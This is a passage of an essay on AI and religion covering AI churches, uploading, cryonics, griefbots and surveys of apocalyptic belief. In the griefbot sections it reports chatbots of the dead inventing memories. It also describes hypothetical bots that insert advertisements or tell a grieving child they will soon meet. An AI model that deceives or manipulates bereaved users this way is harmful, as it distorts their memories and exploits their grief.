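AI churches are evidence that some people have made AI into an explicit religion. They would be much stronger evidence that forecasts of superintelligence are religious if the same people were responsible for the churches and the forecasts. There is some overlap. Levandowski worked on AI and expected it to surpass humanity, and Prisco was on the board of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded. But Good made his argument half a century before Way of the Future existed, and there is no sign that Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo has joined any of these groups.

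Their beliefs also differ. People in the spiral groups think a current chatbot has become conscious, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict what a future machine could do, and their argument doesn't depend on it being conscious. They want governments to prevent the transfer of power that Levandowski hoped to make peaceful. The title of Lopez's LessWrong post about spiralism, "The Rise of Parasitic AI", suggests that Lopez is not a believer.

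The two groups do meet online. Shanahan found the opening for his first conversation on LessWrong. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Janus was known for coaxing Claude into visionary dialogues, and in April 2024 Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, asked on Twitter what Janus was doing with it. Some replies were mystical, and Elmore complained of "mystery cult horror LARPing" (live-action role-play). She later said she had come to like Janus, though she still didn't share the outlook.

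Such exchanges show that the groups read one another, but not how many people belong to both. Researchers could estimate the overlap by asking members of AI churches and spiral groups when they expect superintelligence, and asking forecasters whether they pray to an AI, meditate with one or take part in rituals devoted to it.

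## Mind uploading, cryonics and chatbots of the dead

Most religions say something about what happens after death, and some people now look to technology for an answer. Some want to copy a brain's structure into a computer, some want to freeze a body until doctors can revive it, and others make chatbots that imitate someone who has died. People who choose uploading or freezing hope to survive, whereas most people who talk to a chatbot of a dead parent know that the parent is still dead.

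### Copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how uploading would have to work, but leaves aside whether the result would be conscious or the same person. Researchers would first record how the neurons in the living brain behave. After death they would fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice through an electron microscope, so that software could trace every neuron and its connections. They would then build a computer model whose artificial neurons had the same connections and affected one another in the same way.

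Scientists have made good progress in mapping brains. They have complete wiring diagrams for a worm with 302 neurons and for several adult fruit flies with about 140,000 neurons each, and they are correcting maps of whole brains from young zebrafish. The cost has dropped from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated, and people would have to spend longer correcting the software's mistakes.

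Recording brain activity is much further behind. Nobody has captured the individual electrical spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviour. Large computers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but these used very simplified neurons and did not copy any particular person. The prospects are worse for people who have died, because nobody can now record their brain activity or knows how to work it out from the brain's structure alone.

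Zanichelli and colleagues also explain how a chatbot differs from an upload. A language model trained on a man's diary may imitate his style and opinions well, but if his daughter asks about a childhood holiday he never wrote about, it will probably invent an answer. A true emulation would contain whatever trace the holiday had left in his brain, or would report that there was none. They call the diary model a simulation because it gives similar answers without reproducing the causes of the original ones.

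### Freezing a body

People who expect to die before uploading works can pay a cryonics organisation to preserve their body or head. The organisation replaces the blood with chemicals that stop ice from forming, then cools the body to about −196°C, so that the tissue turns glassy. Alcor, a non-profit in Arizona, had 250 people in storage and about 1,600 members in March 2026, according to Observer's *The Executive Who Sells Cryonics to the Ultra-Wealthy Chasing Immortality* (2026). Members pay more than $100 a month, plus roughly $220,000 to preserve the whole body or $80,000 for the head, and many cover the preservation fee with life insurance. Sözcü's *Gelecekte uyanma umuduyla insanları dondurdular* puts the number of people in storage at 566 in the United States and 109 in Russia.

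Nobody has revived a cryonically preserved person. James Arrowood, Alcor's chief executive, has signed up to have his own head preserved, but he calls revival "the lottery ticket" and would rather talk about keeping donated kidneys usable for longer. Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University, told Observer that he could count on one hand the neuroscientists who take the idea seriously.

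Physicians seem more open to it. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* describes a survey in which more than 300 American doctors estimated the chance that preservation, under the right conditions, could keep enough information in the brain for a future revival. The median estimate was 25.5 per cent. Few doctors study how brains store memories, and keeping the information is much easier than using it to revive someone, so the median is not an estimate of the chance that Alcor's patients will be revived.

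The newest laboratory evidence comes from pieces of brain tissue. Stephen Coles, who studied ageing at the University of California, Los Angeles, died in December 2014 and left his brain to Alcor. In February 2026 the cryobiologist Greg Fahy published a study of samples from it. Sözcü's *Beyni 12 yıl boyunca -146°C'de dondurulmuş halde kaldı* reports that much of the cells' structure returned to its earlier form when he warmed and rehydrated the samples. Another 2026 study found that a mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, regained some of its function after thawing. Both results count against the view that deep cooling always destroys brain tissue, but neither shows that a memory survived.

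The start-up Nectome would pump preserving chemicals through a dying person's brain so that someone could later digitise its connections. Its founder described the method as "100 percent fatal", and the company has no plans to revive the body. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* reports that Altman paid a refundable $10,000 deposit in 2018. He said at the time that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

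Arrowood's lottery ticket sounds like a bet, unlike Altman's "I assume", which sounds like faith. Someone who gives cryonics a 5 per cent chance, and thinks the alternative is certain oblivion, can reasonably spend money on it without believing that it will work. This attitude is unusual for a religion, though Pascal recommended a similar bet on the existence of God.

### Which one is you?

Even a perfect upload might not save the person who paid for it. Suppose a machine scans a woman called Ruth without harming her, which no present method could do, and a computer then runs the copy. The copy remembers Ruth's wedding and lying down in the scanner, and it asks to speak to her husband. Meanwhile, Ruth gets up and goes home.

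Moravec and Kurzweil hold the pattern view, on which a person is a pattern of information rather than a particular piece of matter. Ruth's body has replaced most of its atoms many times, and she is still Ruth. On this view, anything that continues the pattern continues her, whether it is made of cells or silicon. Martine Rothblatt, a technology entrepreneur, described death in similar terms, telling Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that when people die, the information that makes them up "rapidly converges toward total entropy".

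But two things identical to a third must be identical to each other. If the copy is Ruth, and the woman in the coat is Ruth, then the copy is the woman in the coat. They can't be the same person, though, because one could have a stroke on the way home while the other stayed well. Defenders of the pattern view can answer that one person became two at one o'clock, and that each has an equal claim to Ruth's past. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further, arguing that strict identity isn't what we should care about, and that having someone continue our memories, character and plans is about as good as survival.

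Opponents think a person is a living body, or at least a particular brain, so the copy is a new person who wrongly remembers being Ruth. They can ask Ruth at two o'clock whether she would accept a painless death, knowing that the copy will live on. If her pattern is all that matters, she would lose only two hours of memories. Most people would presumably refuse. Yet a scan that destroys the brain would have the same result as agreeing, with the original brain dead and the copy alive.

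Pattern theorists have a good reply. If surgeons replaced Ruth's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that did the same job, and she kept talking throughout, it would be hard to name the moment she died, yet she would end up as a machine. An opponent can accept this and say that Ruth survived because her brain never stopped working. That seems the more cautious position, and it gives people on Nectome's waiting list little reason to expect to survive. The survival of a patient revived from cryonic storage would be less doubtful, since she would wake up with the same brain, although it would have been inactive for decades.

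### The soul and the risen body

Christians faced this problem long before computers, because they expected God to raise bodies that had rotted, burned or been eaten. Augustine considered the case of a man eaten by a cannibal, so that the same flesh had belonged to both men. He thought God would return it to its first owner. An earlier dispute closely resembles the one over Ruth's copy. Two centuries before Augustine, Origen compared the body to a river, whose matter always changes, and thought that what rises is the form that made the body recognisable. Methodius of Olympus objected that if only the form returned, the thing that died would not have risen.

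Thomas Aquinas thought the soul survives death and later rejoins the body, but that a soul alone is not a complete person. "My soul is not I", he wrote. In 1694 John Locke separated the person from both soul and body, arguing that a person goes wherever their consciousness goes. He pointed out that this made it easy to see how someone could be the same person at the resurrection in a different body. Modern versions of the pattern view owe a good deal to Locke, which gives the descent claim some support. But Locke's argument doesn't depend on the resurrection, so an atheist can accept it.

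Christians who believe in bodily resurrection can reject uploading on the same grounds as a materialist, that a copy of a person is not that person. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined monks who own a manuscript in Augustine's handwriting. The monks say it burned centuries ago and God re-created it. Van Inwagen answered that even God could make only a duplicate, because Augustine's hand never touched the new manuscript. He suggested that instead of re-creating the dead, God might secretly remove each corpse, or just the brain, at death and keep it safe, which is very nearly cryonics.

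Uploading doesn't exactly match either doctrine. It doesn't restore the original body, and an upload could do without the new body that Geraci compared to the glorified one. The pattern isn't a soul either. As most Christians understand it, a soul can exist without anything physical to support it and cannot be in two places at once, whereas a pattern can be copied onto a second computer and is lost if the last disk storing it fails. God also plays no part in uploading, so nobody faces judgement, and the upload depends on other people to keep its computer running.

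In *Freeze, die, come to life*, Bernstein (2015) studied transhumanists in Russia, where Fedorov had once taught that raising the dead was a Christian duty. She found that they were in conflict with the Orthodox Church and disagreed with each other about what an immortal body or person would be.

### Immortalists and Terasem

The anthropologist Abou Farman studied American "immortalists", people who hope science will let them live forever. He followed those who pursue cryonics, research on ageing and AI, and also looked at the insurers, lawyers and funeral homes that help to define the end of life. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he rejects the idea that immortalists are religious people in disguise. He argues that secularism has "its own tradition and logic", including an unsolved problem: secular people believe that only matter exists but still think of the mind as something more. Immortalists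 try to solve this problem by conceiving of a self that can leave its body but is not a soul.

In *Biopolitics In Extremis*, a review of the book, Langford thinks this idea of the self has religious origins after all. She argues that people who picture a god outside the world tend to picture a person who can exist apart from the body, and that secular people inherited the habit. Löwith made the same kind of claim about the idea of progress, and hers has the same weakness, because she points to a likeness without showing how secular people got the idea from religion. She is more persuasive about the immortalists' motives. She says they mainly want to see the future, but Farman shows that they are unsure who would wake up. If it were somebody else, freezing yourself wouldn't let you see the future. Langford adds that they rarely seem to imagine a future in which they would be of no use.

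Langford also notes that the book treats the people it studies largely as representatives of intellectual positions and says little about daily life in a cryonics facility. The book is therefore better evidence about the structure of their ideas than about what those ideas do for them.

Terasem comes closer to being a religion in practice. Martine Rothblatt and her wife Bina founded it, inspired by Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels, in which a young woman starts a new faith. Its four tenets are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. In *Terasem Movement Transreligion*, their son Gabriel Rothblatt (2013) calls it a "trans-religion", which people can join without leaving their own faith. He says its rituals include uploading, which means regularly storing personal information, and he describes people whose information is stored as being in "cybernetic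 biostasis".

Terasem members record their thoughts, memories and opinions in "mindfiles". The movement hopes that future software, "mindware", will turn each file into a conscious "mindclone". According to Voice Media Group's *Terasem*, the movement has ashrams in Florida and Vermont, where sessions start with music and a reading. Prisco writes on the Turing Church website that he joins an online gathering on the tenth of every month, and calls Terasem "small but growing". MercatorNet reports more than 32,000 mindfile accounts, but the accounts are free, and people can open one without sharing Terasem's beliefs.

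A mindfile is a very large diary, so Zanichelli and colleagues' objection applies to it. A mindclone might charm Ruth's grandchildren and still have to make up everything she never recorded. Terasem's members could reply that people forget most of their lives anyway, and that a clone with Ruth's values and best stories would be close enough to her. That reply stretches the pattern view a long way, because it requires preserving only the part of her brain's pattern that she typed.

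### Talking to a griefbot

A griefbot uses the same kind of material, but usually somebody else assembles it after the person has died. In a well-known early case, Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to chat with an imitation of his dead fiancée. In 2025 an avatar of Christopher Pelkey, a murder victim, addressed an Arizona court in words his sister had written. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) discusses the Pelkey case.

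Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*, interviewed ten mourners who used chatbots, nine of them men. Some treated the bot as a listener, a friend or a romantic partner. Undark (2024) reports that only five talked to an imitation of the person they had lost, and that most of the ten stopped using the chatbots within a year. Xygkou thinks they used them to get through the early stage, when grief is at its worst.

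For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used such a bot for at least a month. Seventeen had used Doubao, an ordinary chatbot, so mourners evidently don't need a specialised service. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother would be better off dead. She talked to the bot about it and felt forgiven. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel better. A man kept his AI grandfather up to date with photographs of their village, as if the relationship were continuing.

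The bots also affected what people remembered. One woman sent her AI grandmother an old photograph, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the day or the bot had invented it. Another said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. Families also play down such traits at funerals, but a chatbot can respond with new memories.

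*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 16 people aged 22 to 50. Each chatted for about 20 minutes with a bot that spoke as someone they knew who had died, and for about 20 minutes with a narrator bot that described that person. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited its replies. Most participants found the first-person version more vivid and more comforting, though one called it "almost too real". Several ignored the distinction and addressed the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa". Participants cared more about tone than facts. One man lost all sense of his stepfather's presence after a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used.

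One participant seemed close to believing that her dead grandmother was present. Her grandmother had promised to visit her after death, and the participant thanked the bot for "following through on your promise to visit me". She may have sincerely believed this, or she may have been saying goodbye to someone she knew was gone. Li and Lan asked their interviewees whether the conversations were a real form of communication, but do not report how many said yes, so the share who believed the dead were present is unknown. The quotations suggest that such belief is uncommon, and that people can respond emotionally to a presence they don't believe in, as they do at the theatre.

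People who haven't tried griefbots tend to be warier. Lu, Yang and colleagues interviewed 25 university-educated people in Guangdong for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026). Many thought a bot could comfort someone after a sudden death, but one dismissed it as "just a collection of data", and others feared it would stop mourners from moving on.

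Nobody yet knows whether these bots help with grief. The studies recorded what users said but did not compare their grief with that of similar people who had no bot. Grief usually eases with time, so a user who feels better after six months might have felt better anyway. Li and Lan also left out anyone who gave up within a month, and some of those people may have quit because the bot upset them. Many of Manning and colleagues' participants worried that users would become dependent, though they usually worried about other people rather than themselves, and a single session can't show whether they were right.

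### Invented harms and real seances

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, invented three companies to explore the dangers of bots that imitate the dead. At MaNana, Bianca makes a bot of her grandmother for company, and it starts inserting advertisements into their conversations. Paren't lets a dying mother leave a bot for her eight-year-old son, and it confuses him by suggesting that they will soon meet. At Stay, a father secretly buys a twenty-year subscription to a bot of himself for his adult children. One doesn't want it but gets many messages from it, and the other becomes exhausted by it but feels guilty about stopping. They can't cancel the subscription because their father signed the contract.

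These stories can't show how often such harm occurs, but they illustrate problems that interviews with willing adults would miss. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend consent from both the dead person and the user, an adults-only rule, clear reminders that the bot is software, and a dignified way to retire it. Belief that the dead person is present matters most in the child's case, since an eight-year-old may not understand that the voice is only software. The philosopher Adam Buben has a different worry, that such technology may strengthen a wish to replace the dead rather than remember them.

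One griefbot service is called Séance AI (Mundell, 2026, *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones*). Spiritualism began in 1848, when two young sisters in New York State, Kate and Maggie Fox, claimed that knocking sounds in their house were messages from a dead man. Mediums soon offered mourners conversations with particular people they had lost, often for a fee, as griefbot companies do now.

Sitters at a seance usually wanted proof that they were hearing from the dead. The physicist Oliver Lodge, whose son Raymond died in the First World War, was impressed when mediums described a photograph of Raymond that the family had not yet seen. Griefbot users type in the facts themselves, so a correct answer proves nothing to them, which may be why they care so much about tone. Seances and griefbots are more alike in how people excuse mistakes. Mediums blamed poor conditions or confused spirits,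 and one of Li and Lan's interviewees attributed his AI uncle's memory lapses to the uncle's age.

Most users' beliefs seem closer to those of someone who writes a letter to a dead parent. Therapists already use such exercises. Robert Neimeyer, who worked on the 2023 study, told Scientific American that he sometimes asks patients to imagine a dead relative beside them, healed of all pain and ready to talk.

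### What could be tested

People who join Alcor or Terasem hope to survive, though some think it unlikely, while most griefbot users in these studies wanted comfort or a chance to say something they hadn't said while the person was alive. It is easier to test whether griefbots comfort people than whether Alcor or Terasem can help them survive. Researchers could randomly assign bereaved volunteers to use a griefbot or write letters to the dead, then measure their grief after six months and a year. They should include people whose relatives died violently or suddenly, because about half of them develop prolonged grief disorder, compared with about a tenth of people bereaved by natural deaths, according to figures that Lu and colleagues cite.

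Biologists have made a small start on cryonics. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More, a leading transhumanist, and Daniel Barranco reported that worms trained to respond to a smell still did so after deep cooling and revival. Worms are tiny and easy to cool evenly, so the next test would be a trained mouse. Uploading could be tested in a similar way, by teaching a worm a habit, scanning it, and checking whether the model has the habit too.

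No such experiment would settle whether Ruth survives, because her copy would sincerely report that the procedure had worked whether or not the pattern view is true. Even if the engineering succeeded completely, anyone who chose a destructive scan would have to take their own survival on trust.

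## Surveys and experiments on apocalyptic belief, religion and AI

Few people have signed up for cryonics or joined an AI church, but many expect the world to end soon. Psychologists have surveyed the public about that expectation and found that "apocalyptic" believers can be very different from one another. They have also run experiments on whether religious people welcome AI and whether AI weakens religion, but the results are much less consistent.

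### What people mean by the end

Pew Research Center (2022) reported that about four in ten American adults believed humanity was living in the end times. But Christians can believe that the end times began with the apostles, and far fewer people thought Jesus would probably return in their lifetime. Among white Americans 8 per cent thought so, compared with 14 per cent of Hispanic Americans and 19 per cent of Black Americans. Half of evangelicals weren't sure, and 21 per cent thought he wouldn't.

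In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan studied beliefs about the end of the world in general. They first developed a 25-item questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. In mid-2025 they surveyed 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish or Muslim, or had no religion. They registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand, which made it harder to adjust either to fit the results.

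Nearly a third of the Americans surveyed said the world would end within their lifetime. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take this to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, a transformation that may lead to utopia, or a comet destroying the planet. The researchers sought a religiously varied sample, so the national share could be somewhat different.

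### Five dimensions

Earlier studies had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues measured five dimensions of belief. They then randomly assigned each participant to consider an economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological global risk. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending a tenth of the country's GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

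| Dimension | What it measures | How people with high scores responded to the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw them as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Human causation | Whether people will cause the end | Saw them as more severe |
| Divine causation | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supported extreme action less |
| Personal control | How much influence the person has over it | Tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |
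| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good or bad | Those who thought it good tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |

According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These are substantial effects for a survey, though most of the variation had other causes. Political conservatism explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs themselves. StudyFinds contrasts this figure with the other two, but it doesn't measure how well conservatism predicts responses to risk.

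*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the links remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. The researchers could not explain why people who welcome the end would support drastic measures to prevent a disaster. The measures themselves may have appealed to these people, since someone who looks forward to an upheaval may not mind overthrowing the government.

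The survey is less informative about AI than about risk in general. If the five groups were equal in size, only about 280 people considered technological risks, including fewer than 50 from each religious group. Those risks also included disinformation, so a person could rate technological risks as severe without worrying about superintelligence.

### Two believers in a near end

A pollster who asks only whether the end is near would group an evangelical who expects Christ to return within twenty years with a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone in the same period. On the scale that Billet and colleagues developed, the two differ on almost everything else. The evangelical thinks God will cause the end and looks forward to what follows, while the programmer thinks people will cause it, dreads it, and may believe a treaty could prevent it, as in a conditional prophecy.

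Belief in a human-caused end predicted greater concern about present dangers, whereas people who expected a divinely caused end were less willing to support extreme measures against them. Billet says in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now?* that people may be less motivated to support policies on human-caused risks if they think the end is in God's hands. Critics who expect AI pessimists to share the fatalism of some religious believers are therefore comparing them with the wrong group.

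Nonreligious participants were about as likely as the others to think that humans could cause the end of the world, but they scored very low on welcoming it. This fits people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict a catastrophe with nothing good after it, but not Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity. He might not call the singularity "the end of the world", though, so a questionnaire about the end could miss people with his views.

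An older set of five studies suggests one reason why secular people might dread the end of the world more. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes the studies, which compared belief in literal immortality with belief in symbolic immortality, usually meaning living on through one's children, work or country. Extinction would destroy all of these, but not an immortal soul. An atheist who hopes to be remembered therefore has more to lose from the end of humanity than a Christian who expects to go to heaven.

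None of this shows that the AI pessimists' fear is well founded, or that their beliefs don't meet a religious need. It also doesn't show whether the apocalyptic belief or the perception of risk came first. Someone might read about nuclear weapons, decide that a war is likely, and only then conclude that the world will end in her lifetime.

### Thinking about God and trusting machines

If people turn to AI for the same reasons they turn to God, reminding them of God might change how they treat AI's advice. Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported such an effect in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes eight experiments in which people who had been thinking about God were more willing to take AI recommendations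 about films, financial products, dental treatment and romantic partners.

Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which reduces the advantage human advice has over AI advice. They also tested whether AI benefits from being mysterious in the way God is, and found no support for this. They didn't conclude that people mistake AI for a god, so even taken at face value, their experiments gave little support to critics who say that people worship machines.

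Thinking about God may not make people more accepting of AI at all. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five online experiments. FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. In four of the repeated experiments, the correlation between thinking about God and relying on AI was between 0.00 and 0.03, which means that thinking about God accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's choices.

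In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) answered that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instruction to think about God and on how they already feel about AI. Those conditions are reasonable, but if the effect needs them, it is narrower than the one in the original paper's title. Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments, so they haven't disproved all of the original findings. The original paper also included data on the use of robo-advisors (programs that recommend investments) among 53,563 people in 21 countries. These data are correlational, and religious people may differ from others in age, wealth or access to human advisers.

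### Robots and the decline of religion

Other researchers have asked whether AI takes over some of what religion does. People have long prayed for rain, recovery from illness and relief from poverty. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) suggest that people rely less on religion for such help when machines seem able to provide it. They looked for this pattern in four studies that followed countries, cities or individuals over time, and then ran an experiment.

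Across 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, the share of people who called religion important fell by about 3 per cent per decade in those with many industrial robots and hardly changed in those with few. There was a similar difference among 110 American metropolitan areas. Both analyses controlled for other possible causes, such as income. But industrial robots have little in common with a superintelligence, and most people in a country with many robots never work beside one.

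The third study followed 69,021 New Zealanders between 2009 and 2020. Jackson and colleagues had no direct measure of who worked with AI, so they used the importance of programming in each person's job. People whose jobs scored one standard deviation above average had 45 per cent lower odds of believing in God. Jackson and colleagues describe them as 45 per cent less likely to believe, but the difference in probability is smaller. If half the people in average jobs believed, about 35 per cent of these people would.

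Atheists may be more likely to become programmers, so this comparison can't show that programming weakens faith. A better test is whether the same person's belief changes as their work changes. Among the 5,542 people who answered at least six times, moving to a job with more programming was linked to a statistically significant fall of only about 2 per cent in the odds of belief.

The fourth study, which lasted just three weeks, followed 238 mostly Muslim employees of an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI. Those who worked with AI more were later somewhat less religious, even after accounting for how religious they had been at the start.

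In the experiment, 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or another science, then said how far each had strengthened or weakened their religious conviction. Those who read about AI reported less conviction, and the difference was much larger among religious people. Participants also saw AI as less connected to the laws of nature, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it seems almost supernatural. But the question made the study's purpose easy to guess, and answers given minutes after reading three paragraphs don't show that anyone's faith changed for long.

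The studies give some support to the idea that technology can replace religion as a source of practical help. This is a limited version of the function claim, because none of them measured whether people who lost their faith started to expect salvation from AI. A farmer with an irrigation system can stop praying for rain without starting to worship the system.

### Asking everyone

More recent surveys cast some doubt on the idea that AI and religion compete. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025 for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026). People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

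The main explanation was that religious people asked everyone for moral advice more often, including 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. They also tended to see chatbots as more of an authority on moral questions, which explained a smaller part of the link. The second study measured whether people thought of chatbots as humanlike and how much they deferred to authority, but neither trait explained anything further once the researchers accounted for the other factors. This counts against the simple idea that believers treat a chatbot as a substitute god, since they seem to treat it more like another friend to consult.

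Some of the link may come from the questionnaire itself. Zheng and colleagues asked about prayer, moral advice and chatbots on the same seven-point scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". People who tend to choose high numbers would produce correlations among all three, even if the behaviours were unrelated.

Jackson and colleagues found that religious people were less favourable to automation, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. But a person can dislike robots in general and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive her brother. Religious people may also object to AI more in some roles than in others. In a separate study described in Neuroscience News' *Robo-Religion*, Jackson's group found that robot preachers undermined religious commitment. He explained that congregations need leaders who can demonstrate their faith, which robots don't have.

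### Asking the people who fear AI

The most useful data would come from people who expect superintelligence. In community surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers, large majorities have described themselves as atheist, agnostic or nonreligious. Most of them are therefore not conventional believers who have added AI to their faith, as the Mormon transhumanists have. The surveys don't show whether they lost a religion and replaced it or never needed one. They also include only people who chose to answer, and many AI researchers belong to neither community.

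Surveys of the general public don't fill the gap. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 402 American adults that Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano conducted in June 2023. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier and more neurotic people tended to have darker views. This may be because they are gloomier about many things, though a critic might see it as a sign that fear of AI meets an emotional need. The study also predates the AI agents that now worry many people.

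Researchers could give the five-dimension questionnaire to AI safety researchers, AI developers who aren't worried, and specialists in nuclear war or pandemics, and also ask them about their religious upbringing. The comparison with religion would be weaker if the AI safety researchers resembled the nuclear war and pandemic specialists on every dimension except the cause of the disaster, and stronger if they were unusually likely to expect a better world after the end.

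### Answers that cost nothing

All these surveys rely on what people say, and people can say that the world will end without having to act on it. The philosopher Neil Levy makes this point in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog. He cites a poll from May 2012 in which 8 per cent of people around the world named that December as the date of the apocalypse. Few of them seem to have made a point of visiting their loved ones, or to have taken out large loans they didn't expect to have to repay. Levy thinks most were absorbed in a story they didn't really believe.

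By the same test, many of the Americans who expect the world to end in their lifetime may not seriously believe it. A survey respondent who supports spending a tenth of GDP on a danger gives little evidence that she believes in it, because she won't have to pay. Levy contrasts such people with climate scientists, whose anxiety and decisions not to have children suggest that they mean what they say. He thinks it is probably too soon to judge whether the experts who predict disaster from AI are true believers responding to good evidence.

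Some of them have at least given up well-paid jobs. But behaviour is harder to interpret when people hold a belief as a probability. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years should still pay into her pension, because by her own estimate she will probably need it. For the same reason, critics should be cautious about calling her a hypocrite for having a mortgage.

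Billet and colleagues' surveys also covered only Americans and Canadians who were Catholic, Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that they didn't test the link with responses to risk in Canada. Someone raised to believe that the world passes through endless cycles might not understand "the end" as a final event, so the five dimensions may not describe beliefs in India or China nearly as well.

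## Whether religious resemblance is evidence against claims about AI risk

Critics who call belief in superintelligence a religion usually want the public to take it less seriously. Surveys of believers can't show whether the public should, because they measure what people expect, not whether those expectations are correct. The critics need to explain why resembling a religion is a reason to doubt the belief.

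### Cegłowski's argument

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, made the best-known argument of this kind in a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), which Boing Boing summarised in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine strangers in funny robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems ironclad. The listener can take what Cegłowski calls the inside view and judge their arguments, or take the outside view and notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He thinks she should conclude that they are a cult, even if she can't refute them.

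Cegłowski thinks the fear of superintelligence in Bostrom's book deserves similar suspicion. He says atheists can imagine building something just like God, which will be either benevolent or the Devil, and they feel they must act now and need money. He lists four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal: medicine that keeps the body young, scanned brains, simulations of the dead pieced together from other people's memories, and backup copies kept by whoever runs the simulation we may already live in. He says these ideas are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts.

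He doesn't think intelligence protects anyone. In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He cites an essay by Scott Alexander, who had read a series of crackpot histories and believed each one until he noticed that they contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that on such subjects his feeling of being convinced was very weak evidence.

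Cegłowski only hints that earlier beliefs of this kind turned out false. Others have made that the centre of the argument, including some effective altruists. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Stories about a powerful being who will soon save or destroy everyone attract people whether or not they are true, because they offer hope, urgency and an important part to play.
2. The number and intelligence of the people who believe such a story are therefore weak evidence for it.
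3. People have told many such stories, and the ones whose dates have passed were false.
4. The claim that superintelligence will save or destroy everyone is a story of this kind.
5. Nobody can yet check the claim by experiment, and a long abstract argument can convince clever people of almost anything.
6. People should therefore distrust the claim, even if they can't find the mistake in the argument for it.

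This argument is much better than saying that the belief looks like a religion and so must be false. It concludes only that distrust is warranted, and it doesn't require believers to be stupid or dishonest. Arithmetic also gives some support to the worry about long arguments. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent. The same is true of a ten-step argument about interest rates, so the calculation doesn't depend on any resemblance to religion.

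Much of Cegłowski's talk is about what the belief does to people. He says it makes programmers grandiose, encourages rich men to think they are Batman, and distracts the industry from surveillance and poverty. These may be good reasons to dislike a subculture, but they don't bear on whether its forecast is right. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this point in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), arguing that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security mainly by asking whether they liked Leo Szilard's temperament.

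### When the origin of a belief matters

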